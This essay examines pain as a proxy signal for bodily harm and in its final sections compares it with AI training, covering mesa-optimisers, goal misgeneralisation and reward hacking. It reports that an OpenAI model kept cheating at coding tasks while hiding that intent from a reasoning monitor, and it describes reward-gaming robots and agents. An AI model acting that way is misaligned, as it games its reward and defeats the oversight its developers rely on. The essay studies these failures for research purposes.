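The forgetful worker moves to gentler work when his knee hurts. Once the pain fades, the heavy work seems harmless again and he returns to it, on average 6.6 times in a career. The worker with a memory never goes back. In 2,000 pairs of simulated careers, 69% of workers with both pain and memory worked longer than the same workers without them, and none stopped earlier, though 23% produced less.

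In this model, remembering pain helps because a knee hardly recovers from wear. If the same worker had a sprain that healed completely, a memory that never faded would put him in the avoidance trap. How quickly an animal should forget a pain depends on how well the tissue heals, so an animal that forgot every pain at the same rate would be too cautious with some injuries or too careless with others.

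Maass also found a case where remembering was harmful. A simulated care robot that lifts patients could work out the strain of every task from its motors, including tasks it had not done recently. Sensing the strain extended its service from about 51 months to 323, but adding a memory shortened that by 34 months. He concludes that, in general, a pain-like signal helps when nobody can predict the danger to a particular body, and when that danger is easy to avoid but does serious harm if ignored. The size of the benefit for floor layers is less certain, because the simulated day puts more load on the knees than the measured working days it draws on. When he capped the share of work that loads the knees, the benefit turned into a loss.

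### Treatments that try to undo the learning

If learning keeps pain going, new experience should reduce it. In exposure therapy, a patient who is afraid to lift groceries out of a car lifts increasingly heavy baskets while a therapist helps her compare what she feared with what happened. This gives her the painless attempts she missed by avoiding lifting. Eckert and colleagues report that exposure seems to reduce disability from chronic low back pain more than cognitive behavioural therapy does. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, and has small effects on pain.

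Cordier and Diers describe a treatment based on Fordyce's ideas. The patient's partner learns to respond when the patient is active instead of when the patient moans. The patient takes medicine at fixed times and uses a weekly timetable to resume pleasant activities. They report that the treatment works especially well on the behaviour that goes with pain, in people with chronic back pain and with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain.

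Ashar, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care*, tested a treatment aimed at patients' beliefs about their pain. They recruited 151 people in Colorado who had had back pain for ten years on average. A third had an hour with a doctor and then eight sessions of pain reprocessing therapy over four weeks. Therapists presented the pain as a false alarm from the brain and helped patients reconsider it while sitting or making movements they feared. Another third received an injection of salt water that they knew was a placebo, and the rest continued their usual care. Patients rated their average pain over the past week from 0 to 10.

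| Group | Before | After treatment | A year later | Rating of 0 or 1 after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain reprocessing therapy | 4.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Placebo injection | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 10 of 51 (20%) |
| Usual care | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5 of 50 (10%) |

For every two people treated, the therapy left about one more free or nearly free of pain than the placebo did. A press article from Ashar's university, CU Anschutz's *Pain reprocessing therapy reduces chronic back pain for years, study finds*, reports that more than half of the therapy group were still free or nearly free of pain five years later. Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* also reports that the therapy group had less pain than the comparison groups at five years. Its headline is right to call the pain mild, since the average at the start was only about 4.

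The effect may be smaller elsewhere, for several reasons. Two of the researchers who developed the therapy delivered it themselves. Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and those in the placebo group had far less time with a sympathetic professional. Patients who had spent nine hours hearing that pain is a false alarm may also have hesitated to report that they still felt it. Most of the patients were white college graduates, and Reynolds, writing for the US National Institutes of Health, calls for studies of more diverse groups and other kinds of chronic pain.

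The trial is also better evidence that learning is involved than it is for any particular account of how that learning works. Ashar and colleagues found that weaker belief in pain as a sign of damage statistically accounted for part of the benefit, as one would expect from Eckert's model. But this analysis was not planned in the trial's protocol, and relief from pain could itself weaken the belief. The patients had also practised movements they feared, such as bending, and that practice alone may have got them out of the avoidance trap. A trial could separate the two explanations by teaching one group the new belief and having another group only practise the movements.

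Brain scans taken while a device stretched the patients' backs showed that parts of the prefrontal cortex responded less after the treatment than before it. The patients had already been in pain for years, so the scans can't show whether brain activity soon after an injury predicts whose pain will last.

### The case for a continuing injury

A sceptic can reply that many people with chronic pain have learned nothing wrong, and that their pain continues because their joints are still inflamed or their nerves are diseased. Khalid and Tubbs describe one way this can happen. After a nerve injury, some C fibres die, and fibres that normally carry touch connect to the spinal cells that the C fibres used to reach. Touch may then hurt for as long as the new connections last, and repeated tries cannot correct that because each try hurts.

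The sceptic can also point out that Ashar and colleagues excluded anyone whose leg hurt more than their back, a common sign of pressure on a nerve, and so left out many of the people least likely to benefit. The researchers estimate that doctors can find no definite cause in the back itself in about 85% of cases of chronic back pain. But an undetected cause may still exist, and a scan of the spine doesn't show whether nociceptors are firing.

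Ashar and colleagues could reply that patients recovered quickly. Twenty patients in the therapy group already had spinal scans, which all showed at least one abnormality, with a median of four. The examining doctor judged that none of these was causing the pain. Four weeks of therapy can hardly have repaired worn discs, yet two-thirds of the whole group became free or nearly free of pain. For these patients, permanent damage cannot have been enough to keep the pain going.

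That reply does not rule out a continuing signal from the back. The brain can turn down signals from real injuries, as it apparently did for Beecher's soldiers, and it may do the same with signals from a mildly inflamed joint once a person stops fearing his back. The therapy would then have relieved the pain without correcting any mistake about the tissue. The outcome of exposure therapy doesn't reliably identify the cause of the pain either. If the pain fades with practice, faulty learning is a likely cause, but if it doesn't, the patient might have a diseased nerve or might, like Eckert's simulated patient, be unable to treat harmless sensations as evidence.

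Numbing the suspected source would be more informative. Doctors could inject a local anaesthetic on one day and salt water on another, without telling the patient which was which. If only the anaesthetic stopped the pain, signals from that place were still contributing to it. If neither did, the source would have to be in other tissue or in the nervous system. Researchers could then give pain reprocessing therapy both to patients the anaesthetic had helped and to those it had not. If the therapy worked only for the second group, it would probably be correcting a false belief. If it worked equally well for both, it would more likely be a general way of reducing pain.

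## When the world changes or the signal becomes the target

Pain can mislead even when the nerves and learning work as they always have, because its usefulness depends on conditions outside the nervous system. Some researchers think a change in those conditions explains much chronic pain. In their view, human bodies suit a life of walking, digging and carrying, and hurt because so many people now sit all day.

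*Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* requires, as a first test of any such claim of mismatch, that the condition be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. No ancestral population survives, so researchers usually study people who still live mainly by farming, hunting or gathering their own food.

### Backs on farms and in offices

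The hypothesis is most developed for the lower back. *Associations of back muscle endurance with occupational back muscle activity*, a study of farmers and office workers in Rwanda, compares the back muscles to guy wires that steady the spine. People who rarely load these muscles lose endurance in them, which makes the spine less stable and easier to injure. The study cites evidence that poor endurance more than triples the risk of a first episode of back pain, and that active subsistence farmers have greater endurance.

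If weak muscles were the main cause of back pain, people who do hard physical work should have little of it. *Musculoskeletal disorders and pain in agricultural workers in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* pooled 33 studies of farm workers, and *Predictors of Low Back Pain Risk Among Farmers in Rural Communities* gives a figure for farm workers in two rich countries.

| Farm workers in | Low back pain in the past 12 months | 95% confidence interval |
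|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62% | 46–76% |
| Asia | 54% | 48–61% |
| South and Central America | 29% | 11–50% |
| United States and Ireland | 37% | not given |

Farm work clearly doesn't prevent back pain. But these figures compare farmers with other farmers, and many of the farmers may work for wages with modern machinery. Surveys also cover different recall periods. For Latin America, *Predictors of Low Back Pain Risk Among Farmers in Rural Communities* cites rates of only 11–20% and warns that under-reporting may have made them too low.

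The Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian forest, provide a better comparison. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* (Stieglitz, 2024) reports that they have more pain in their muscles, bones and joints than most populations. But their rate of chronic pain is within the usual range, although nearly all the comparison figures come from richer countries. The Tsimane attribute more than 85% of their pains to work and accidents, such as carrying heavy loads or falling out of trees. This is plausible, because scans show that 36% of Tsimane men have a fractured vertebra in the upper or middle back, compared with 11% of men in Los Angeles.

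These results count against the simple claim that modern life causes most back pain. They don't refute the claim about muscles, because the Tsimane could have stronger backs than office workers and also injure them more often. Following villagers who move to desk jobs would help separate the two effects.

An older explanation for back pain is that humans walk upright. *Lower back pain* explains that the inward curve of the lower spine places the upper body over the hips, which makes standing easier but increases the forces that push one vertebra forward over the next. Stieglitz calls the change to two legs, six to eight million years ago, an early mismatch. Worn spinal joints appear in a human relative that lived 3.6 million years ago, and spinal disease is less common in chimpanzees and gorillas than in humans. But a problem that has lasted millions of years isn't new, so "trade-off" seems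 a better name. Such a trade-off would give both farmers and office workers bad backs, which is roughly what the surveys find. Knee arthritis is a better candidate for a recent mismatch, because it is about twice as common now as in historic and prehistoric populations.

But a spine or knee can be mismatched to modern life and still produce accurate pain. If sitting weakens a woman's back and she then injures it, her pain correctly signals the injury. Pain itself is mismatched only if modern life has changed how well it tracks harm. Nesse and Schulkin suggest some ways this could happen. People now get far fewer cuts and bruises than their ancestors did, which might change their sensitivity, and they take drugs that their ancestors did not have. Women also have many more menstrual cycles, which some researchers connect with chronic pelvic pain. None of these ideas has much evidence, and even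 *Reconfiguring Pain Interpretation Within a Social Model of Health*, which favours the mismatch view, finds "extraordinarily little scholarship" on the subject.

### A by-product or a call for help

Chronic pain may have no function in any environment. If it comes from uncontrolled sensitisation, it should occur wherever people get hurt. The Tsimane figures fit this view, but they also fit several others.

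Another possibility is that some human pain evolved to bring help. The forum post *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?* summarises this argument from the paper *The pain of altruism*, whose main example is childbirth. The cervix takes hours to open, which hurts a great deal but does no particular damage. The danger comes later, at the birth itself. Difficult births do not explain the pain, because marmosets have an even tighter fit between head and pelvis, and large hoofed animals give birth to big young with little sign of distress. Human mothers differ from both in having helpers. The pain of early labour would then be a false signal of damage that brings help in time for the birth.

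This idea could extend to lasting pain. Stieglitz reports that 80% of the Tsimane have at some time cut themselves badly enough to be unable to work, typically for a week and in one case for 300 days. Others had to feed them, so pain that kept help coming would have been useful. But helping takes food and effort, so helpers would have a reason to ignore pain that never ended.

The evidence on how company affects pain is mixed. Patients report more pain in front of a comforting partner, which could come from an inborn call for help or from the learning that Fordyce described. But *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?* reports that people with little everyday support had less pain when a partner was present.

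Readers of the post raised other objections. One was that cluster headaches are among the worst pains known, yet nobody in the distant past could have done anything about them. Another reader answered that they may be an accident of the pain system, which is plausible, but defenders of the theory could give the same answer for any pain it fails to explain. The post's inference that solitary animals feel less pain also doesn't follow, because pain that makes an animal rest an injured leg is useful even if no other animal notices.

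### Relief without repair

Balduzzi's simulated wirehead improved its score by changing its own pain response while its body deteriorated. People can't adjust their nerves as directly, but they can take painkillers.

Suppose a man's knee pain is 5 every evening, and a painkiller reduces it to 1. The pill brings the same relief whether the knee is sound or wearing away, so he can't tell from the relief which is true. If the knee is wearing away and he walks further because it hurts less, the extra damage may not trouble him for years, and by then he is unlikely to connect it with the pill.

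The faster joint damage that Nesse and Schulkin report in osteoarthritis patients on anti-inflammatory drugs may be an example. The evidence would be stronger if researchers randomly assigned patients to drugs that relieve pain equally well but affect inflammation differently, and recorded how much the patients walked. If losing the pain causes the damage, joints should wear faster with every effective drug, and mainly in patients who became more active. If one drug harms cartilage directly, joints should wear faster in patients on that drug even when they walk no more than the others.

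Opioids may also prolong the pain they relieve. Nesse and Schulkin cite an experiment in which rats given repeated doses after surgery stayed in pain for longer. They ask whether this is nerve cells' usual adjustment to a drug or something special to pain. Because relief comes within minutes and the added pain comes days later, a learner may credit the drug with the relief but blame the surgery for the added pain. This one result in rats is a reason to care about how long people take opioids after an operation, though it does not show that they should refuse them.

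Some people who injure themselves say that it briefly relieves unbearable feelings, and the relief that follows when any pain stops may contribute. The cause of the distress remains, and the person is now also wounded. Pain should discourage self-injury, but according to *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?*, damage that people do to themselves hurts less than the same damage from another source. The paper it summarises explains this by saying that people don't need help against themselves. One reader suggests instead that people brace themselves for pain they expect. Whichever explanation is right, the finding fits poorly with Branwen's view that pain checks our plans, since pain seems weaker when the damage is planned.

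Every painkiller acts on the signal, but taking one is often sensible. By the alarm rule, the choice depends on how much harm the pain would have prevented. Guarding a healed back does more harm than it prevents, so relieving the pain helps. But suppose a torn ankle has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking during a game, and a break would do 100 times as much harm as missing the game. Playing on a painkiller would then do ten times as much harm, on average, as sitting out. A woman in labour with a midwife beside her loses little by having an epidural, because even if the pain evolved to bring help, she already has help.

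A useful test for wireheading is whether the person would still choose relief after learning that the pain signaled real damage. A patient who takes a pill because an examination found nothing wrong is relying on better information than the pain, and would presumably stop if a later scan showed a fracture. Bob Gross's team knew that his ankle was badly injured and numbed it anyway. The test does not apply to a dying patient whose pain may be accurate but who can do nothing to reduce the harm, because morphine takes nothing useful from him. People also care about comfort for its own sake, which fitness does not measure, and may reasonably accept some risk to a joint for a good night's sleep.

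### Animals and plants that borrow the alarm

Other species can profit from an animal's pain too. Chilli plants make capsaicin, which activates the receptor that normally responds to burning heat, so a mammal that bites a chilli feels burnt although the fruit is cool. This helps the plant because mammals tend to crush the seeds, while birds, whose version of the receptor barely responds to capsaicin, swallow them whole and spread them. Ticks, which feed for days, benefit from reducing pain. Their saliva contains substances that bind or break down some of the chemicals that would make the bite itch or hurt.

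Defensive venoms usually hurt at once, so the attacker lets go. The Arizona bark scorpion's venom causes this pain without damaging tissue. *Structural and Functional Characterization of a Novel Scorpion Toxin that Inhibits NaV1.8* explains that the venom's toxins switch on Nav1.7, the sodium channel missing in the children from Pakistan who felt no pain. The pain is still an accurate warning for most small mammals, because other toxins in the venom can stop them breathing.

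The southern grasshopper mouse eats these scorpions. *Defensive Venoms* (Niermann, Tate and colleagues, 2020) describes mice that ate as many as six in a row while being stung. Changes in a muscle channel make the mice nearly 30 times as resistant to the venom as laboratory mice. In 2013, Ashlee Rowe and her colleagues discovered how the mice also avoid most of the pain. The venom switches on Nav1.7, but the signal needs a second channel, Nav1.8, to reach the brain. In grasshopper mice, the venom binds to an altered form of Nav1.8 and blocks it. The mouse licks the wound for about eight seconds and then stops reacting, because the venom now acts as a painkiller. While this effect lasts, it might also hide a real injury.

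Venom researchers disagree about whether a predator would learn to ignore a sting that hurts but does no harm. Justin Schmidt, who studied insect stings, thought that pain only signals harm and that the venom must also be toxic for the signal to keep working. Grasshopper mice made a test possible because a bark scorpion's sting hurts them briefly but is otherwise harmless. Niermann and colleagues offered each mouse a bark scorpion and an equally heavy stripe-tailed scorpion, whose sting the mice do not seem to feel. The mice ate the bark scorpion first in only 3.7% of trials. When the researchers glued small tubes over the stingers, the mice attacked both kinds equally often and more often ate the bark scorpion first, so they had been avoiding the sting, not the taste.

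But the pain did not protect the scorpions for long. After eating the first scorpion, mice attacked an armed bark scorpion in 21 of 56 trials, compared with 77 of 90 when neither scorpion could sting. In another experiment that included wild-caught mice, they attacked it in 24 of 35 trials. Niermann and colleagues suggest that a venom may have to do damage to deter a predator more strongly. But these mice feel the sting for only a few seconds, so a harmless sting that hurt for an hour might have worked just as well.

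### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and pain fits some better than others.

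*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a patient chooses the exercise that hurts least, and that differences in pain between exercises come half from differences in harm and half from chance. An exercise that hurts 4 points less than average will then be, on average, only about 2 points less harmful. This is hardly a collapse, because the least painful exercise is still the best guess at the least harmful one. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it.

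In *extremal* Goodhart, someone pushes the measure so far that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, resting a sprained ankle for a few days reduces both pain and harm, but months in bed may keep the pain low while the muscles waste. The example is imperfect because the ankle also heals during those months, so part of the change comes from time rather than the amount of rest.

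How badly things go at the extremes depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies this with the equation

*M* = *G* + ξ

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. If the gap follows a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare, and a higher *M* continues to indicate a higher *G*, though less and less strongly. If huge errors are common enough, the relationship can reverse among the highest values of *M*. To apply this to pain, let *G* be the harm behind a pain. Suppose 1,000 pains reflect harms between 0 and 10, with an error that is usually below 2 but is 50 in five cases. The five worst pains are then all errors, and the harm behind them is no greater than usual. Cluster headaches may be an error of this kind. If so, the worst pains are the ones that tell us least about harm.

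The *causal* variant fits best. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as a case in which a measure and a goal go together without one causing the other, so changing the measure may not change the goal. Torn tissue causes pain, but a painkiller that removes the pain does not mend the tissue. The fit is incomplete because pain also makes people protect the injury, so removing it can make the injury worse.

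In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else games the measure. Chillies do this to mammals, which avoid the fruit because their pain system responds to it as it would to heat. A scorpion with a lethal sting is a weaker example, since the pain of its sting accurately signals danger to most attackers. Plants and scorpions don't have to intend this, because those that cause pain in the right animals leave more descendants.

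None of the four covers the case of the vaccination needle. Pain became a bad guide to needles because people invented vaccines, not because anyone was trying to increase or reduce pain. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people try to change the signal itself, so it explains painkillers better than it explains cases where the world has changed.

### A general theory of proxy failure

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that one process produces all such cases. The rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, while tailless rats ran around the city and some people bred rats for the money. The paper calls the officials the *regulator*, fewer rats the *goal*, tails the *proxy*, and the residents, whom the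 regulator rewarded, the *agents*.

According to the theory, pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The regulator must reward or select agents by the proxy, and the system must be complex enough that agents can produce the proxy without achieving the goal. Doing so often requires fewer resources, so agents find ways to do it sooner or later, even by chance. The regulator can't reward the goal itself because it cannot observe the goal directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what agents do, and needs a single scale on which to rank agents.

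John and colleagues treat competing plans and habits in the brain as the agents. Their example is addiction, in which a drug raises dopamine, one of the brain's signals of value, without providing anything valuable. The brain then strengthens the habits that led to the drug. It also becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and loses interest in other things. Pain fits the same scheme. Taking a foot off a thorn reduces both pain and harm, a painkiller reduces only pain, and a vaccination reduces harm but causes some pain. A learner that responds only to pain values the painkiller as much as stepping off the thorn, and it avoids the vaccination.

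In economic models of pay, an employer should attach a weaker reward to a measure that workers can distort, which is why many firms pay fixed wages. This seems to conflict with Nesse's alarm rule, which favours too much pain over too little. Both can be right, because for most of history animals had few ways to reduce pain except by protecting the injury. When there is an easy way to reduce pain without protecting the injury, stronger pain can backfire, as it did when Brand's patient disconnected the wire.

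The article was published with replies from critics, one of whom denies that two of its ecological examples are failures. In some marsupials, more young are born than the mother has teats, and the newborns race to reach one. John and colleagues think strong forearms let newborns pass the mother's test without being healthier, while the critic stresses the resources needed to produce such traits. Another critic blames Hanoi's rat problem partly on the French sewers, where the rats flourished, and sees the bounty as only one part of colonial exploitation.

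For pain, the most important objection is that rules of thumb also rely on proxies, yet rewarding people for using a good rule doesn't usually ruin it. This may be because the person who follows the rule also wants the result. An animal's nerves and habits likewise share a body and mostly survive or die together, so a spinal reflex gains nothing by reducing pain without reducing harm. This may explain why pain generally works, and it suggests that the theory applies mainly where an action can change pain without changing harm. John and colleagues do not claim that failure is inevitable, and they admit that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether more complex systems fail more.

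Economists could also question the case of addiction. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' behavior reflects their preferences. On that view, somebody who ruins a knee with painkillers preferred comfort to the knee. John and colleagues reply that this view rules out failure by assumption. The reply seems right for people who are trying to stop, since what they do conflicts with their stated aims.

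### What keeps pain honest

Pain would fail more often if the body relied on a single sensor. Heat, pressure and chemicals from damaged cells can each cause pain, and a person's sensitivity to one does little to predict their sensitivity to another. Still, these warnings are only partly independent. If three warnings were fully independent, a new substance with a 10% chance of blocking each would block all three only once in 1,000 times. But mutations in the gene for Nav1.7 remove the pain of burns, cuts and pressure together, and opioids act on pathways that many kinds of pain share. Having several sensors therefore protects well against a fault in one of them, but much less well against something that acts later in the pathway.

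Natural selection also continues to correct the signal. John and colleagues compare this with a market, where a firm that pays its staff for the wrong things may go bankrupt. In grasshopper mice, for example, pain that drove a resistant mouse away from a safe meal was a false alarm, and mice that felt less of it presumably ate better and left more young.

Selection of this sort is slow. Suppose one in 1,000 copies of a gene is a variant that makes people a little less likely to harm themselves with painkillers, and that it increases the number of their descendants by 1% each generation. The variant would take about 700 generations, or 17,000 years, to make up half of all copies. Chemists first isolated morphine about 200 years ago, only eight generations. Selection acts even more weakly on back pain in old age, because most people have finished having children by then. For new drugs, people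 have to make the correction instead, through prescription rules, advice from doctors and the patient's own decision to stop.

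## Whether the comparison with machine learning holds

AI safety researchers compare natural selection with machine learning because in both cases a process that selects by results produces something whose aims can differ from what the process selected for. But natural selection needs thousands of years to correct a misleading pain, while a company can change how it rewards an AI system in an afternoon. Researchers also disagree about which parts correspond. Some compare the training of an AI system to evolution, so that avoiding pain corresponds to a goal the system has learned. Others compare training to a single lifetime, so that pain corresponds to the reward the system learns from.

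### Evolution as training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network scores better by some measure. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this could produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks those that do best by a standard stored inside it. They call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word for "below". A system counts as an optimiser only if it searches, so a bottle cap is not one, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle.

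Two objectives are then at work. Training selects the weights θ by the base objective *B*, while the network selects its behaviour π by its own mesa-objective *M*:

best θ = arg max E[*B*(π(θ))], where π(θ) = arg max E[*M*(π, θ)]

*B* scores only the behaviour, so any *M* that leads to good behaviour during training does equally well, even if it would lead to different behaviour afterwards. Suppose engineers reward a system for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. A system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, the second system will go skilfully to the chairs. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation.

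In this comparison, fitness is the base objective and the animal is the trained system. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out inherited responses. Humans also plan, and they judge their plans by aims such as avoiding pain. They can therefore do things that selection never favoured, such as deciding not to have children.

Hubinger and colleagues also describe how a learned aim can serve the base objective without being the same thing, if a third factor promotes both. For pain, that factor is intact tissue, which reduces pain and increases fitness. An animal that wants less pain protects its tissue as a means, and its fitness increases as a side effect. A painkiller reduces pain without protecting tissue, so the animal can get what it wants with no benefit to its fitness.

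To some extent, they also take the case of evolution as proof that a learned aim can part from the base objective.

### A lifetime as training

Steven Byrnes draws the comparison differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) He matches the human genome to the code that engineers write, learning within a lifetime to training, and an adult to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution. Byrnes expects them to design learning algorithms the way people designed flying machines, by studying wings and air rather than breeding thousands of random machines and keeping the ones that stayed up longest. They would perhaps use automatic search to tune a few settings.

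He thinks one part of the brain plans and learns from rewards that another part calculates. Pain belongs to the part that calculates rewards, and the part that learns from them acquires a child's fear of stoves.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed a theory of what such learning produces. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend. If this happens often enough, it creates an influence on the person's decisions that becomes active around friends. Pope and Turner call each such influence a shard. A burn would instead weaken the thoughts that led to it, leaving an influence that becomes active near stoves.

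| | Evolution as training | A lifetime as training |
|---|---|---|
| What does the training | Natural selection | Learning from experience |
| Fitness | The objective in training | What the reward was meant to promote |
| Pain | What the trained system aims to avoid | A negative reward |
| Fear of pain | A prediction that serves this aim | An aim that the reward has taught |
| Failure to expect | Goal misgeneralisation | Reward misspecification |

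Two versions of a cleaning robot show how the failures in the last row differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that engineers reward for clean floors, but that has come to value the act of sweeping up dust. Given the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, takes up an older example in which the reward counts each mess the robot cleans, so the robot makes messes to clean up. The two robots behave much the same, but they can be told apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. A low score means the reward was right and the robot learned the wrong goal, while a high score means the reward was wrong.

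The same test shows why the two comparisons classify cases of pain differently. A basketball player who numbs a damaged ankle with an injection and then breaks it does badly by fitness, so on the evolutionary comparison he is pursuing a misgeneralised goal. But the injection greatly reduced his pain, so on the lifetime comparison the reward was at fault. The man in the avoidance trap, who never bends although bending no longer hurts, does badly by both measures. His case shows that, on the lifetime comparison too, a learner can acquire the wrong aim even when the reward is accurate.

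### Whether evolution could have done better

Critics of the evolutionary comparison argue that evolution could not have selected for caring about genetic fitness. Selection can favour only variants that exist, and our distant ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have cared about it more than the others. On this view, the fact that humans did not evolve to care about fitness is weak evidence about whether training could make an AI system care about something it can represent.

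Hubinger and colleagues note that engineers adjust a network's weights directly, rather than through an intermediary like DNA. A current language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want before it is trained with rewards, so the relevant concepts are already available to it.

Even with a good concept of a door, the system in the maze could still head for red things, because nothing in training distinguished the two aims. More varied training would help, and so can the timing of the reward. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. A system that aims to light the lamp behaves the same as one that aims to press the button, but if the reward arrives only after the delay, it must be for the lamp. Pain usually follows an injury too soon for its timing to teach an animal anything similar about fitness.

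Another objection, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, is that evolution is not a person and has no goals. The essay allows that one can restate the argument without goals, by comparing evolution to the score that training improves. The restated argument holds, but it leaves out what engineers intend. They want something, write down a reward that only approximates it, and then get a system whose aims may differ from both. Evolution has no intention behind its score, so the comparison can illustrate how a learned aim differs from a score, but not how a score differs from what somebody intended.

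### One training run or many

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to treating the ancestral world as training and the modern world as where the trained system is used, because people learn all their lives. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outrun its developers' control.) An ancient hunter and a modern office worker are thus two separate training runs in different environments, not one system before and after its release.

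Pope adds a calculation to show how much evolution differs from engineering. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes, and death erases what the brain learned, apart from whatever culture passes on. A developer who copied this would have to give nearly all the computing power to an inner learner, train it on an objective that leaves out what people want, and leave it unsupervised. Pope considers this an obviously dangerous design.

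For pain, Pope's argument moves the fault from the learning to the reward but does not remove it. A modern child learns afresh, but from a pain system that natural selection shaped in a different environment and that has not been updated since. A child who learns to avoid needles is learning correctly from an outdated reward. A company that reused an old reward function for a new kind of task could expect the same problem, even without an inner learner.

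Machine learning also has some nested learners. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a network that must choose the left or right arm of a maze, where the reward occasionally changes sides. Training across many such mazes sets the network's weights. The weights then stay fixed, but the network can store recent failures in memory and switch sides after a few of them. A slow process has produced a fast learner, much as evolution did. Pope replies that this nesting has rarely been worth the extra computing. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of it.

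His practical point is harder to answer. Evolution tests an animal only by whether it survives and breeds, while developers can stop training halfway, inspect the system, change the reward and train it again. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well inspection works on a model that was learning to cheat at programming tasks. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read the first one's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. It kept cheating but stopped mentioning this in its reasoning. Developers may therefore lose the advantage of inspection if they make its results part of the reward.

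### Whether people pursue their reward

People don't spend their lives minimising pain, although one might expect them to if a lifetime is training and pain is a negative reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this expectation misunderstands what reward does.

His example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to value pizza and friends. Similarly, an engineer might press a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to pick up the rubbish. The robot may later discover the button, but nothing has trained it to want the button pressed.

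Textbook proofs seem to imply the opposite, because they show that certain learners end up with whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Turner replies that those learners must try everything. Such a learner would eventually travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug, whereas a real person can avoid addiction by never trying it.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Branwen disputes Turner's conclusion and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world. The simple learner that stores a value for touching the stove falls outside that limit, because it compares predicted rewards every time it acts. People also plan. They can foresee that a dentist's drill will hurt and decide to block the pain signal itself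 by asking for an injection beforehand.

In a footnote, Turner concedes that most people offered either pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza would choose the pleasure. Pain seems to be an even clearer example of people caring about a feeling itself, since they pay for relief even when they know it heals nothing. But most people would presumably choose an hour of severe, harmless pain over painlessly losing a finger. They care about both the pain and the finger, and neither concern can be fully explained by the other. This fits the lifetime comparison, in which pain teaches people to value their fingers, provided that they can also come to care about the pain.

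People also change what they want without any new reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less. He proposes that a learner should treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, not as the thing to maximise. *Shard theory is it true for humans* makes the related criticism that Pope and Turner's theory leaves out influences on learning from higher up in the brain. The back pain patients who improved after therapists told them their pain was a false alarm are a possible example. A learner that stored only past rewards could not have used that information, but it would have learned something from the movement the patients also practised.

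### Coins, keys and reward models

Both failures have occurred in trained systems. Lehman recalls an early case from Karl Sims's work on virtual creatures. Sims wanted creatures that could walk, and he rewarded forward motion in simulated evolution. This produced tall, rigid creatures that moved forward by falling over. It was a case of reward misspecification, because the creatures did well by the reward he had written.

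The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from the video game CoinRun. In 2021 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained AI agents to run past obstacles and collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end, where they earned nothing. When the researchers moved the coin in only 2% of the training levels, the agents made this mistake much less often.

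Another of their experiments is closer to how animals acquire fears and wants. Agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had come to value the keys themselves, which had only been a means of opening chests, much as a person may keep protecting a back that no longer needs it.

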